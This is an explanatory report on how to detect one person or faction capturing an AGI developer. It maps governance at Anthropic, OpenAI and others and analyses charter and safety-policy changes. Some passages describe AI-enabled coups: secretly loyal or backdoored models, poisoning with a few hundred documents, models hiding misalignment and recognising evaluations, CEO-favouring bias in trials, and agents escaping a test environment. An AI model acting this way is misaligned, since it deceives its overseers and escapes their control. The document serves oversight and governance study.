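# Early-warning signs that one person or faction is taking control of an AGI developer

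## What capture means and what a warning sign has to do

An AGI developer is a company that aims to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) uses that definition and names OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies with this stated goal. Leaders of such companies have described the technology as dangerous, and some have accepted limits on their own power that ordinary technology firms don't have. For example, a board may have a duty to put a public mission ahead of profit, a trust may choose some of the directors, and a published policy may forbid a release until the company has run certain tests.

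A check is a person, body or rule, inside or outside the developer, that can refuse, stop or reverse a decision of its leadership. Examples include boards, trustees and regulators. Some developers are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' profit. Their charters are also checks if somebody has the standing to enforce them. All these bodies can act only on what they know, so they rely on information rights (enforceable rights of a director, trustee or regulator to receive information or see records), oversight teams (staff whose job is to test, question or block the developer's own systems and decisions) and outside evaluators (independent organisations that test the developer's models or inspect its safety work).

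Many people who seem to act as checks on a developer can only warn. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the capacity of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. By that standard, most outside evaluators are not a check on their own, because they can investigate and publish but cannot stop anything. The paper also calls a stop authority "a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it, so a formal power does not automatically meet the standard either.

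Capture happens when one person or faction gains lasting control over decisions that these checks are meant to constrain, usually while the checks still exist on paper. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so a founder who makes sure nobody can overrule him has captured the company even if he sincerely believes that only he can handle the technology safely.

Open defiance, in which leadership refuses or overrides a decision that a check had the right to make, is related to capture but easier to see. Either can happen without the other. An executive who has filled the board with allies has no need to defy it, so a lack of open conflict is poor evidence that the board still works. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed chief executive Sam Altman and then took him back within days. The crisis became news because the board was still independent enough to try to remove him.

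### What capture is not

"Capture" often means an industry's influence over the agency that regulates it. That problem is separate from one person or faction taking control of a company, because an industry can influence its regulator while every developer in it keeps a working board, and a chief executive can take over a company whose regulator is honest. Both problems occur together when a faction pressures a regulator to remove an outside check on the faction.

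Ordinary commercial drift is harder to tell apart from capture, and is probably the main source of mistaken warnings. Developers under pressure from rivals and investors shorten tests, loosen policies and lose cautious staff even when nobody has taken control. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe the result as an arrangement of companies, capital and countries in which "no one is positioned to say no", and that includes the chief executive. *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies “No”*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and its investor Microsoft would oppose him and might well replace him.

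If that is right, he has not captured OpenAI in the sense used here, whatever his influence day to day. Under drift nobody can refuse, whereas under capture one person or faction can, and the others cannot overrule the refusal. So it helps to ask who gained discretion from any given change. A developer that drops a safety test because a competitor has just released a model may only be drifting. Moving the power to waive the test from a committee to the chief executive goes beyond drift because it gives one person more discretion, even if the same model ships on the same day.

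Capture differs from loss of control to an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a paper from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, defines loss of control as a system diverging so far from its authorised constraints that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the outcome. A captured developer's systems may be entirely obedient to the wrong person.

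The distinction becomes less clear as AI does more of a developer's work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tracks how developers delegate three functions to AI agents: doing research, reviewing it, and deciding what to do next. Developers have delegated decision-making least, and chief executives, chief scientists, safety committees and the officers who run safety policies still make consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to deploy a model. The report focuses on the risk that a misaligned system inherits those decisions. But replacing a human reviewer with an agent also removes a person who might have objected to an order from above, which matters for capture even if the agent works exactly as its makers intended.

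### One defensible step at a time

The best-studied version of the pattern comes from politics. In *On Democratic Backsliding*, Bermeo (2016) named it executive aggrandizement. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one by one, through legal channels and without a coup. The defining feature is that each change is put to some kind of vote or lawfully decreed by an elected official, so the leader can present it as the will of the people.

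Turkey is her main example. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan won a referendum on about two dozen constitutional changes, one of which let the president name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law gave the justice minister power over appointments to the council that governs judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. In Ecuador, 82 percent of voters backed Rafael Correa's proposal for a constitutional assembly, which then forced Congress into permanent recess and took over its functions.

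Bermeo gives several reasons why opponents struggle to respond. Bad intent is hard to prove, because established democracies also change their electoral and media laws all the time. The institutions under attack often have real faults, so their defenders end up defending corrupt politicians or ruthless media owners. Judges and journalists who protest look like special interests. And because the slide is slow, there is no single outrage to mobilise people. The leader may also have a reasonable argument for the changes. Each of Correa's three elected predecessors had been driven from office early, and Bermeo reads his changes, like Erdoğan's, as predictable reactions to recent history.

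All of this applies readily to an AI company. Directors retire and a nominating committee replaces them. A safety team merges with a product team to reduce duplication. The company makes an exception to a policy that delayed a launch, then makes the exception standard practice. These steps all happen in healthy companies, each has a business reason that may well be sincere, and an employee who objects can expect to be told that she is protecting her own department. A chief executive who has survived one attempt at removal has the same incentive as Correa to prevent another.

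A company's board can quickly dismiss a chief executive without proving misconduct, which legislatures generally cannot do to a president. But there is no general presumption that power in a company should be divided, as there is in a constitutional state. Founders with majority voting rights are common and lawful, so an observer first has to work out which limits on power a particular developer has accepted.

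Bermeo's account of recovery also applies poorly to companies. She argued that incremental backsliding is easier to reverse than a coup because some competition survives, citing the Venezuelan opposition winning the legislature in 2015. But a pro-government assembly took over the legislature's powers in 2017, which weakens her example. A company has no opposition party. Its equivalents are directors, employees who can leave, and rivals that employees, customers and investors can go to.

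### How AI could remove the need for consent

AI developers are a special case because their product could replace the people whose cooperation a leader needs. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) how one person or a small group could use such systems to seize a state. The paper lists company executives among the most likely culprits, alongside heads of state and military officials. It identifies three risk factors, all of which depend on AI well beyond what existed in April 2025. Its scenarios end with robot armies, but most of them begin inside a developer.

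**Singular loyalty.** Institutions today depend on people who can stall, resign, leak or refuse an illegal order, and an AI workforce might do none of these things. Forethought does not expect AI systems to be completely obedient by default, but it worries that decisions that look reasonable could make them so. In one of its scenarios, a company builds a system to replace senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits as well, but management successfully argues that these would hurt productivity. The system will later carry out legal orders that no conscientious engineer would have accepted.

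An AI model may favour the chief executive without being trained to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes 5,757 trials with eight frontier models from eight laboratories, in which models told that they reported to the CEO cut long-term investment to lift short-term earnings when the CEO's bonus was at stake. The effect did not appear in a placebo version, where the metric had no bearing on the bonus. Skewing an investment recommendation is far from helping someone disable a board, but directors who are briefed by a system that answers to the chief executive have a reason to ask how it was instructed.

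An AI system with a **secret loyalty** appears to serve the institution while working for a hidden principal. A chief executive with obedient AI researchers could order them to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which could then pass it on to their successors. In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish this from a basic backdoor, in which a trigger phrase sets off bad behaviour. Basic backdoors are already feasible, but they judge that current models lack the situational awareness and agency to scheme persistently on somebody's behalf, though later models may have both. That judgement could soon be out of date, because Pistillo and colleagues report that models are getting better at hiding misalignment and at recognising when they are being evaluated.

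**Exclusive access** could give one or a few people far stronger AI than everybody else has for cyberattack, strategy or persuasion. Forethought expects developers to restrict dangerous capabilities, for good reasons, but notes that the restrictions may not apply to the chief executive, who could demand unmonitored use, citing productivity or legal liability. As AI takes over research, fewer employees will need access to the best models.

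The factors reinforce each other. Openly loyal systems can insert secret loyalties into other systems, and exclusive access makes this harder for outsiders to detect. A secretly loyal system can then underperform for everyone except its principal.

An observer needs to know which of these would leave evidence in the institution as well as in the model. Exclusive access should leave the most, because somebody has to grant the permissions, exempt an account from logging, or divert computing power to a private project, and in a company of any size several people will see the request. Singular loyalty should show up in the documents that set out how models must behave, in arguments over those documents, and in the replacement of staff who had the authority to object.

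Secret loyalties leave little that an outsider could see. The evidence would be in training data, code histories, and digital fingerprints of the model, and there might be very little of it: Banerjee and Aarne cite an Anthropic experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion parameters. An indirect sign is the weakening of rules that protect against secret loyalties, such as review of training code by several people, separate teams for separate stages of development, and auditors with access to the data. A person who wanted to insert a loyalty would first have to get past these rules. But developers also relax them simply to move faster, so relaxed rules only suggest that someone may be trying to insert a loyalty.

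### Why a large lead changes the problem

Checks on a company's leadership work because leadership still needs something from other people. Staff who threaten to quit have leverage while the company cannot run without them, and investors have more influence when there is a rival worth funding. An auditor can catch behaviour the company has hidden if her tools are roughly as good as the company's. Forethought argues that a developer far ahead of its rivals may stop needing any of these people, and that it could then extend its lead by buying up chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

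It is uncertain how soon a capture could happen, but some of its preconditions are developing quickly. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's estimate that its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI R&D in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. By their account, Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The developers expect that an early lead could grow into a lasting one once models help build their successors.

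None of that establishes that one company will pull ahead of the others. Forethought holds that the danger persists with several comparable developers but is much greater with one. Past successes are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. A staff revolt changed one company's course in 2023, but that is little evidence that a revolt would work at a company that no longer needs most of its staff.

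Forethought's reasoning suggests that many leaders would be opportunists, who consider seizing power only when they find that they could. Opportunists have no plot to discover beforehand, so watching for evidence of intent would miss them. Tracking who has acquired the ability to override everyone else would work better.

### What a useful signal looks like

Intelligence agencies have dealt with a related problem since the early Cold War, when they wanted warning of missile launches and troop build-ups. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply the agencies' method, known as indications and warning, to loss of control over AI. An indicator is something one would expect to see if the threat were developing, and an indication is documented evidence that it has occurred.

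An indicator of capture is an observable event or measurement that is more likely if capture is under way than if it is not, such as the board losing its direct line to the safety team. An indication is evidence that such an event has happened, such as a dated memo ending the team's weekly briefing to the board. Keeping the two separate helps prevent the common mistake of treating a long list of things that could go wrong as a record of things that have.

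Four further terms say how much an indicator is worth:

- Lead time is the time between a signal becoming visible and the point at which the checks can no longer act on it.
- A base rate is how often something happens in general, before anyone considers particular evidence.
- A false alarm is a signal that appears although no capture is under way.
- A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a signal is under capture than without it.

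Stronger evidence of capture tends to arrive later. Open defiance has a very high likelihood ratio but may leave almost no lead time. The departure of a safety researcher can come years earlier, but researchers leave every fast-growing company, so most departures will be false alarms. The signs worth the most effort fall between these extremes, and each needs its own estimate of how often it appears in companies where nothing is wrong.

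Those estimates are the weakest part of the subject. IST could cite documented instances of all seven of its indicators of loss of control, some of them from controlled experiments, but nobody can run a controlled experiment on the capture of an AI company. Even on a generous count, there are perhaps a dozen serious developers with little more than a decade of history between them, and observers don't agree that any case was a completed capture. Some do allege one. The commentary *AI 161 Part 2 Every Debate on AI*, for example, says that OpenAI "successfully stole most of the company from its nonprofit". Others can describe the same restructuring as a lawful bargain that left the nonprofit with a great deal of money, which that commentary itself concedes.

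No indicator of capture has been validated on an AGI developer. Evidence about what tends to precede capture has to come from governments, ordinary companies and partial cases at AI developers, so any likelihood ratio for an AGI developer depends on a judgement about how well those cases transfer.

Warning signs also change once people start watching for them. Bermeo records that blatant election-day fraud declined while harassment and disqualification of opposition candidates rose, and several studies she cites attribute the shift to election monitors, who made crude fraud riskier. Similarly, a leader who knows that outsiders count board departures can keep the directors but stop giving them information.

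## Map who holds which power, and track changes to charters and safety policies

An observer cannot tell that a check on power has weakened without knowing how strong it was before. So the first step is to map the developer's powers in a table, with one row for each check and columns for who holds it, what it can stop, who can remove the holder, who can amend the rule behind it, and when somebody last used it. Observers can then record each later change to a charter or safety policy by updating the cells it affects.

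### Filling in the map

Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to answer three questions in public, and the same questions are a good way to fill the table:

- Who inside the company can refuse, and who answers for a decision to go ahead?
- Who outside the company reviews the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens once AI builds new AI faster than people can check it?

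The rows for directors, committees and safety officers come from the question about insiders, and include only those who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent. The rows for trustees, evaluators and public officials come from the question about outsiders. As of October 2026, the paper had found no laboratory that had described anyone outside the company who could stop anything.

The question about AI building AI makes timing part of the map, because a committee that needs two months to review a model has no real power over one released after a month. The paper's example is the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Engineers saw some unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. The paper recommends that each developer publish how long a system took to build and how long an independent team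 took to check it, but warns that neither number shows the system is safe.

The paper also requires an answer to include a named person, a date, a number that somebody else could measure, and either a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation or an admission that nobody has. It gives the most weight to the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. The number of stops is harder to interpret, because frequent stops may mean that reviewers are vigilant or that the work they review is sloppy.

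The column for last use matters because powers weaken when nobody uses them. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and voiced concerns about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The column for removal shows who can fire the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension, which is the paper's test of independence.

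The paper does not claim to have shown that its measures work, and three of its four authors build tools for this kind of decision review. It also acknowledges that a published map shows an attacker where to apply pressure. An outside observer can use the questions without accepting the rest of the proposal, because here the questions only need to show which cells nobody can fill.

Anthropic is the easiest developer to map, because it had to describe its structure to investors. It filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, on 26 October 2026. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

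Two special shares carry most of the power. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, holds the Class T share, which elects a majority of the board. The seven co-founders hold the Class F share through Founder LLC. That share carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

| Check or power | Who holds it | What it can stop | Who can remove the holder | Who can amend it | Last known use |
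|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class T share | The trust | Nothing directly; it elects and removes four of seven directors | Trustees appoint new trustees | A large enough majority of stockholders | Appointed a director, April 2026 |
| Board | Four directors elected by the trust, three by general vote | Any management decision; it can replace the chief executive | The trust for four seats, the founders' vote for three | Board and stockholders together | Appointments are public, refusals unknown |
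| Board's safety and risk committee | Directors Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell | Depends on the committee's charter | The board | The board | Unknown |
| Class F share | The founders, by majority | Unwanted mergers, shareholder proposals, rival candidates for three seats | A founder's vote lapses on leaving | Board and stockholders; founders for Founder LLC's own rules | Created at the listing |
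| Responsible Scaling Policy (safety policy) | Company leadership | Training or release that fails its conditions | The board | The board | Pause pledge removed, February 2026 |
| Embedded outside evaluators | Independent testers, promised in September 2026 | Nothing; they can investigate and warn | Depends on the contract | Parties to the contract | Untested |

The last column mostly records appointments, because outsiders can find out when the trust chose a director but not when a director told management no. The person the trust is most likely to need to restrain is the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust has no direct power to dismiss him. The trust would have to persuade the directors it elected to act, or replace them and wait for the new ones to do so.

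### Where the other developers start

OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation in October 2025 and left it under the control of a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, which appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the change in exchange for commitments. Delaware's published statement of no objection lists several that belong on a map:

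- On safety and security questions, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission and not shareholders' returns.
- The foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release.
- The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, stays off the corporation's board but may observe its meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, Kolter included, were to have no seat on the corporation's board.

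The last commitment exists because the two boards had almost the same members, including Sam Altman. A foundation whose directors also run the company is largely supervising itself, so a second outside director matters more to the map of who holds power than one extra seat normally would. The deadline was October 2026, so observers can check whether the commitment was met.

The attorneys general are an unusual entry because the company did not choose them and cannot replace them. But the agreement may not be permanent. A critic quoted by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked for changes if its structure got in the way of listing at a reasonable valuation. The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) describes OpenAI as the industry's next major listing, so a request to change the agreement is a specific sign to look for.

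Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet and has no shareholders of its own. Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of its votes but no longer run the company day to day. DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and Google ended those talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, answers to Alphabet's management, which answers to Page and Brin. Alphabet could block a faction inside DeepMind from taking control, but nobody inside DeepMind has the formal power to refuse Alphabet.

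Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairman, and holds around 60 percent of the votes. Elon Musk's xAI merged into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, and SpaceX's stock market listing in June concentrated power in Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

Most warning signs in this field track the loss of a check on power, so they apply poorly to companies like Meta and xAI, which never accepted many checks and whose founders already hold full control. Directors may leave Meta's board for all sorts of reasons, but their leaving doesn't give Zuckerberg a power he lacked. The absence of warning signs at either company is therefore not reassuring. The remaining things to watch are mainly outside the boardroom: regulators, courts, staff who can leave, and any safety policy the company has published.

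### Four questions to ask of any amendment

Once the map exists, an observer needs a way to sort the important amendments from the rest. It helps to put the old and new texts side by side and write down whom the old one limited. Then ask:

- Does the change move power towards that person or group?
- Does it remove somebody's veto, or make the veto harder to use?
- Does it change who appoints or dismisses the holder of a check?
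- Does it only reword the text?

Rewording a policy is harmless only if every check still applies in the same cases as before. Suppose a safety committee can block releases, and a revision has it "advise the chief executive" on them instead. Even if most of the other changes are improvements, the revision removes a limit on the chief executive, who now decides. Changing a definition can weaken a check less visibly. If the committee may block only "critical" models, whoever rewrites the definition of "critical" decides which models it can block.

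Changes to the amendment rules should be tracked in the same way. Lowering the majority needed to amend a trust doesn't immediately take power from the trustees, but it makes every later amendment easier to pass.

Sometimes there is no old text to compare, as when a private company lists its shares and adopts public-company rules for the first time. Reviewers can then compare the new rules with the default that the company chose not to follow. It also matters who lost power. A founder who takes power from investors escapes commercial pressure, which may be good or bad for safety, while taking it from the trustees frees him from the people meant to hold him to the mission.

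If the answer to any of the first three questions is "yes", it is worth finding out who proposed the amendment and who objected, though a "yes" alone does not show capture.

### Anthropic's trust before and after the listing

The trust that Anthropic announced in 2023 would elect a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority, and its trustees would choose their own successors. Under what Anthropic called failsafe provisions, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic did not specify the size of that supermajority in the announcement.

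That last provision already made the trust weaker than it looked. Fortune treats it as a kill switch for investors, and reports on a paper that rates Anthropic's arrangement above OpenAI's but doesn't present it as a solution to the underlying tension. On the map, investors were a check on the trust, which was a check on the company's leaders.

#### What stayed the same

The trust kept its power over the board and has used it. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that the trust had appointed Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and that trust-appointed directors now made up a majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston answered "Kinda" in a forum comment on whether the trust really elects a majority, as Anthropic had promised it would by September 2027.

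The trustees still choose new trustees. The company says the trust appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported, five days before the prospectus became public, that Christopher Stubbs, a physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, had also joined. The founders therefore don't choose the trustees or, formally, the four directors the trustees elect. This is the best evidence against reading the new structure as a capture.

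The trustees' backgrounds still matter. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees from central banking or national security would depend heavily on what the company's own experts tell them.

#### What the founders gained

The Class F share is new. Before the listing, ordinary stockholder votes limited what the founders could do, and now the founders decide those votes. Their economic stake is much smaller than their voting power. The seven founders together own about 10 percent of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* puts Dario Amodei's own holding at about 2 percent.

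The Straits Times reports that a majority of the seven founders directs the share, so four people who together own around 6 percent of the company can decide a general vote. Each continuing founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The number needed for a majority falls as founders leave, so if two left, three of the remaining five would be enough. A founder's resignation therefore belongs on the map, even if it is amicable.

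UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays a CNBC report, notes Anthropic's warnings that the founders' votes don't depend on their economic stake and that nobody can dilute them. The founders would therefore keep their voting share even if they sold their stock. Anthropic also warned that the structure could make it harder to remove directors through a stockholder vote or to carry out an unwanted merger. The answer to the first of the four questions is therefore yes, because power moved towards people whom stockholder votes used to limit.

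Press accounts have differed on who chooses the seventh director. The prospectus cover recognises only two kinds of director. The trust elects the Class T directors, who hold a majority of the authorised seats, or at least four on a board of seven. Stockholders elect the rest in a general vote, which 50.1 percent is enough to win. This arrangement matches The Tech Portal's count of four seats for the trust, and it gives the founders control of the seventh seat as well as the two that the Amodei siblings presumably fill. A separate agreement could still give someone the right to nominate a candidate, since the cover has no rule on nominations.

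Four of the board's directors owe their seats to the trust and three to the founders. If the founders' three vote together, they need only one of the other four to win a vote.

#### Who can overrule the trust

The most important cell in the Anthropic map, and the hardest to fill, is who can amend the trust. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees support them. Non-founder employees receive new Class E shares, which let them vote only on certain matters, so if he is right, overruling the trust would be one of those matters.

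If he is right, the listing made it harder for outside investors to use the old kill switch, which protects the trustees from a takeover by people who want higher profits. But it also brought the people whom the trust exists to restrain closer to being able to use it. Anthropic's employees would still have to agree, and they might well refuse, unless the likely objectors had already left or AI systems had replaced them.

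This is one commentator's interpretation of a long legal document. Readers can check it in the prospectus, under "Our Governance Structure and Its Goals" and "Description of Capital Stock", by looking for the exact majorities, whether the Class F votes count towards them, and what happens to the four trust seats if the trust loses its share. If those seats passed to a general vote while the founders still held Class F, the founders could fill the whole board.

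Anthropic has planned for the trust's share to disappear or change hands. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that directors would then still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions, and that the company says it wants to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". A duty to a public purpose is a much weaker check than a trustee's power to dismiss directors, because somebody has to go to court to enforce the duty.

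#### The nominating committee and the staggered board

Nasdaq normally expects independent directors to choose a listed company's board candidates, and exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder elects most of the board. The trust is a check on management, but its power over the board makes Anthropic a controlled company. Anthropic has used the exemption to relax another check on management by putting Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the nominating committee.

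There was no earlier rule to amend, since a private company has no such duty. Measured against the Nasdaq default, the answer to the question about appointments is yes, because an executive now helps choose candidates for the body that oversees executives. Her seat matters a good deal if the committee sends the trustees a shortlist for the trust's four seats, but if the trustees do their own searching, it has little effect beyond what the founders' vote would have decided anyway.

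The Standard also describes a change that takes effect only after most of the founders have gone and the Class F share has ended. The board would then split into three groups with three-year terms, so no single annual vote could replace the whole board. Many large American companies have abandoned this arrangement because it protects directors from shareholders. Here it would protect a future board from investors after the founders can no longer do so, and would do nothing for the founders themselves.

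#### Power grab or insulation

Anthropic argues that its mission needs protection from financial pressure. In its prospectus, it calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and that Amazon and Google each hold stakes worth more than $100 billion. An ordinary listed company with those commitments and shareholders would find it hard to delay a profitable model. The Straits Times reports that the plan spreads power across seven people, in contrast to Musk's position at SpaceX, and that the founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity.

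The same facts can also support calling it a power grab. In the newsletter article *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, Popular AI (2026) accepts that the structure could protect long-term research from demands for quick returns, but objects that a small group will decide questions of safety, access and acceptable use, perhaps for years, whatever shareholders or customers think. The seven left OpenAI together and have worked side by side ever since, so needing a majority of four may not restrain any one of them much.

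Anthropic could have insulated itself from investors just as well by giving the 50.1 percent of votes to the trust instead of the founders. One defense of its choice is that a handful of part-time trustees who appoint their own successors would then have held all the power, and no one could have corrected them. But the company's argument against investor control does not explain why the founders in particular should benefit.

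On the evidence so far, the founders have gained lasting control over stockholder votes but not over the board majority meant to restrain them. This falls short of capture, though it puts them closer to it than they were in 2023. Further warning signs would be a lower majority required to change the trust, fewer founders in Founder LLC, or trust-elected directors who all come from the nominating committee's list.

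### xAI, OpenAI and the safety policies

Musk founded xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, a type of company with a duty to the public. By May 2024 the company had dropped that status. CNBC reported the change in August 2025, while Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its founding purpose.

The test gives a clear result, because xAI's benefit corporation status limited the people who ran it and the change freed them from that limit. But the map shows that the limit was weak. Generally, only directors and shareholders can enforce a benefit corporation's duties, and Musk controlled the company. The change removed a check that nobody was likely to use against him, so it is poor evidence that he was gaining power. It is better evidence of how seriously the company took the commitment in the first place.

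The change in OpenAI's mission wording is an even weaker signal. In its tax return for 2023, the nonprofit described its mission as building AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The return for 2024 changed this to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Critics noticed that "safely" was gone. But the newer wording is close to that of the charter OpenAI published in 2018, and a mission description on a tax form doesn't give anyone a veto or a board seat.

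This change counts as a rewording under the four questions, with one reservation. Directors and attorneys general judge the company's conduct against its mission language, so a looser statement in a binding document would make every later challenge harder to win. The text to watch is therefore in the certificate of incorporation and the commitments to the attorneys general, not on the tax return.

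Safety policies govern important decisions more directly than charters do. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which safeguards a dangerous model needs before release. A new clause allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This gives the executives who approve releases more discretion over requirements that had limited them.

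However, OpenAI can use the clause only if it first confirms that the risks have changed, judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and keeps its safeguards at a more protective level. It must also acknowledge the adjustment publicly, so any use of the clause should leave a dated announcement that outsiders can look for. An adjustment that came to light some other way would be a worse sign than the existence of the clause.

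In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change gave more discretion to the leaders whom the old rule had limited, because they now judge how far ahead the company is and what follows from that.

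But it did not obviously move to any one of them. Both companies said they loosened their rules because of competition, and two rivals doing so ten months apart looks more like commercial drift than a takeover at each.

Public promises do not restore a deleted rule. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that on the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said. He may mean it, but the statement names no condition that would trigger action, sets no date and gives no one the power to enforce it. Mowshowitz found a more guarded position in the prospectus, which is that Anthropic will admit embedded evaluators unilaterally but will slow its pace only if the rest of the industry does.

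### How much a changed document is worth

Changes to charters and safety policies leave a written record, so observers can confirm that a clause changed without trusting an anonymous source or guessing at a motive. Even people who disagree about Anthropic can read the same share terms. The delay before outsiders learn of a change varies far more than its legal importance would suggest.

| Change | Whom the old text limited | Result of the test | When outsiders learned |
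|---|---|---|---|
| xAI drops benefit status | Musk and the directors | Moves power to them, but the check was weak | About 15 months later |
| OpenAI's mission on its tax return | The nonprofit's directors | Rewording | A year or more later |
| OpenAI's clause on competitors | Executives who approve releases | Moves power to them, with conditions | At once |
| Anthropic removes its pause pledge | Company leadership | Moves power to them | At once |
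| Anthropic's Class F share | The founders, through stockholder votes | Moves power to them | Weeks before it took effect |

Anthropic's stock market listing shows how short the warning can be even when a company follows the rules. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft prospectus. Press reports of special shares for the founders appeared in September, the public filing came on 26 October, and trading began 24 days later. Outsiders had little time to argue for different terms, though investors could decline to buy.

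A single amendment is only modest evidence of capture, because healthy companies make such changes too. The evidence is much stronger when a change passes over the objection of the body that loses power, or when several changes in a row benefit the same person. It is also stronger when a company keeps quiet about an amendment it would normally announce.

Some of the most important documents may never become public. The rules of Founder LLC, the trust agreement, the charter of a safety committee and any private agreement on how to vote shares are contracts or internal papers, and a company can change them without altering its certificate of incorporation. An observer who tracks only public documents could therefore miss an important change.

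Other delays are avoidable. xAI's change of status was on file with Nevada for more than a year before a news organisation reported it, because few people were looking. Anyone who keeps a map should check corporate registries on a fixed schedule, read each annual tax return when it is published, and save a dated copy of every safety policy, because developers often replace the old version on the same web page.

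## Check what directors and trustees are told

A director could hold every power on that map and still lack the information to use them. To stop a release, for example, she has to know before the decision that it is coming and what might be wrong with it. By then she also needs some evidence besides management's own account.

Withholding information is also easier than most other ways to disable a check on power. Firing a director or rewriting a charter takes a vote and often leaves a public record, but someone can leave a bad test result out of a briefing without either. That person can say the meeting was short or the result was preliminary, which may be true. The directors often can't tell whether it is, because they don't know what they haven't seen. Former OpenAI director Helen Toner has said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release in 2022 from Twitter.

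### How information reaches a board

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets any director examine the company's books and records for a purpose reasonably related to her position. If the company refuses, she can go to the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, where the company must prove that her purpose is improper. This is a strong legal right, but she has to know which records to ask for, and by the time she sues, she has already fallen out with the company. Once they are openly at odds, the company may be able to withhold its lawyers' advice on the dispute.

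Trustees don't have a director's inspection right, because they aren't directors. Anthropic's trustees hold the Class T share, so they should at least have the narrower inspection right that Section 220 gives stockholders. Since Delaware amended the law in March 2025, a stockholder with a proper purpose mostly gets formal documents such as minutes and board presentations.

Standing reports help directors who don't know what to ask for, because they arrive without being requested. But management usually writes them, so a board that relies on them alone gets only management's view of the company. Direct access to safety staff lets directors compare the reports with what the people who ran the tests think, especially if they meet without executives present.

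Contracts can also require a company to notify trustees or regulators before it takes certain actions. These duties are often the easiest to enforce, because a court can check whether the company sent the notice. But they tend to cover corporate events such as mergers and charter amendments, rather than dangerous test results.

### What the court found missing at Boeing

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee the safety of its aircraft, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn of the Court of Chancery refused to dismiss the case.

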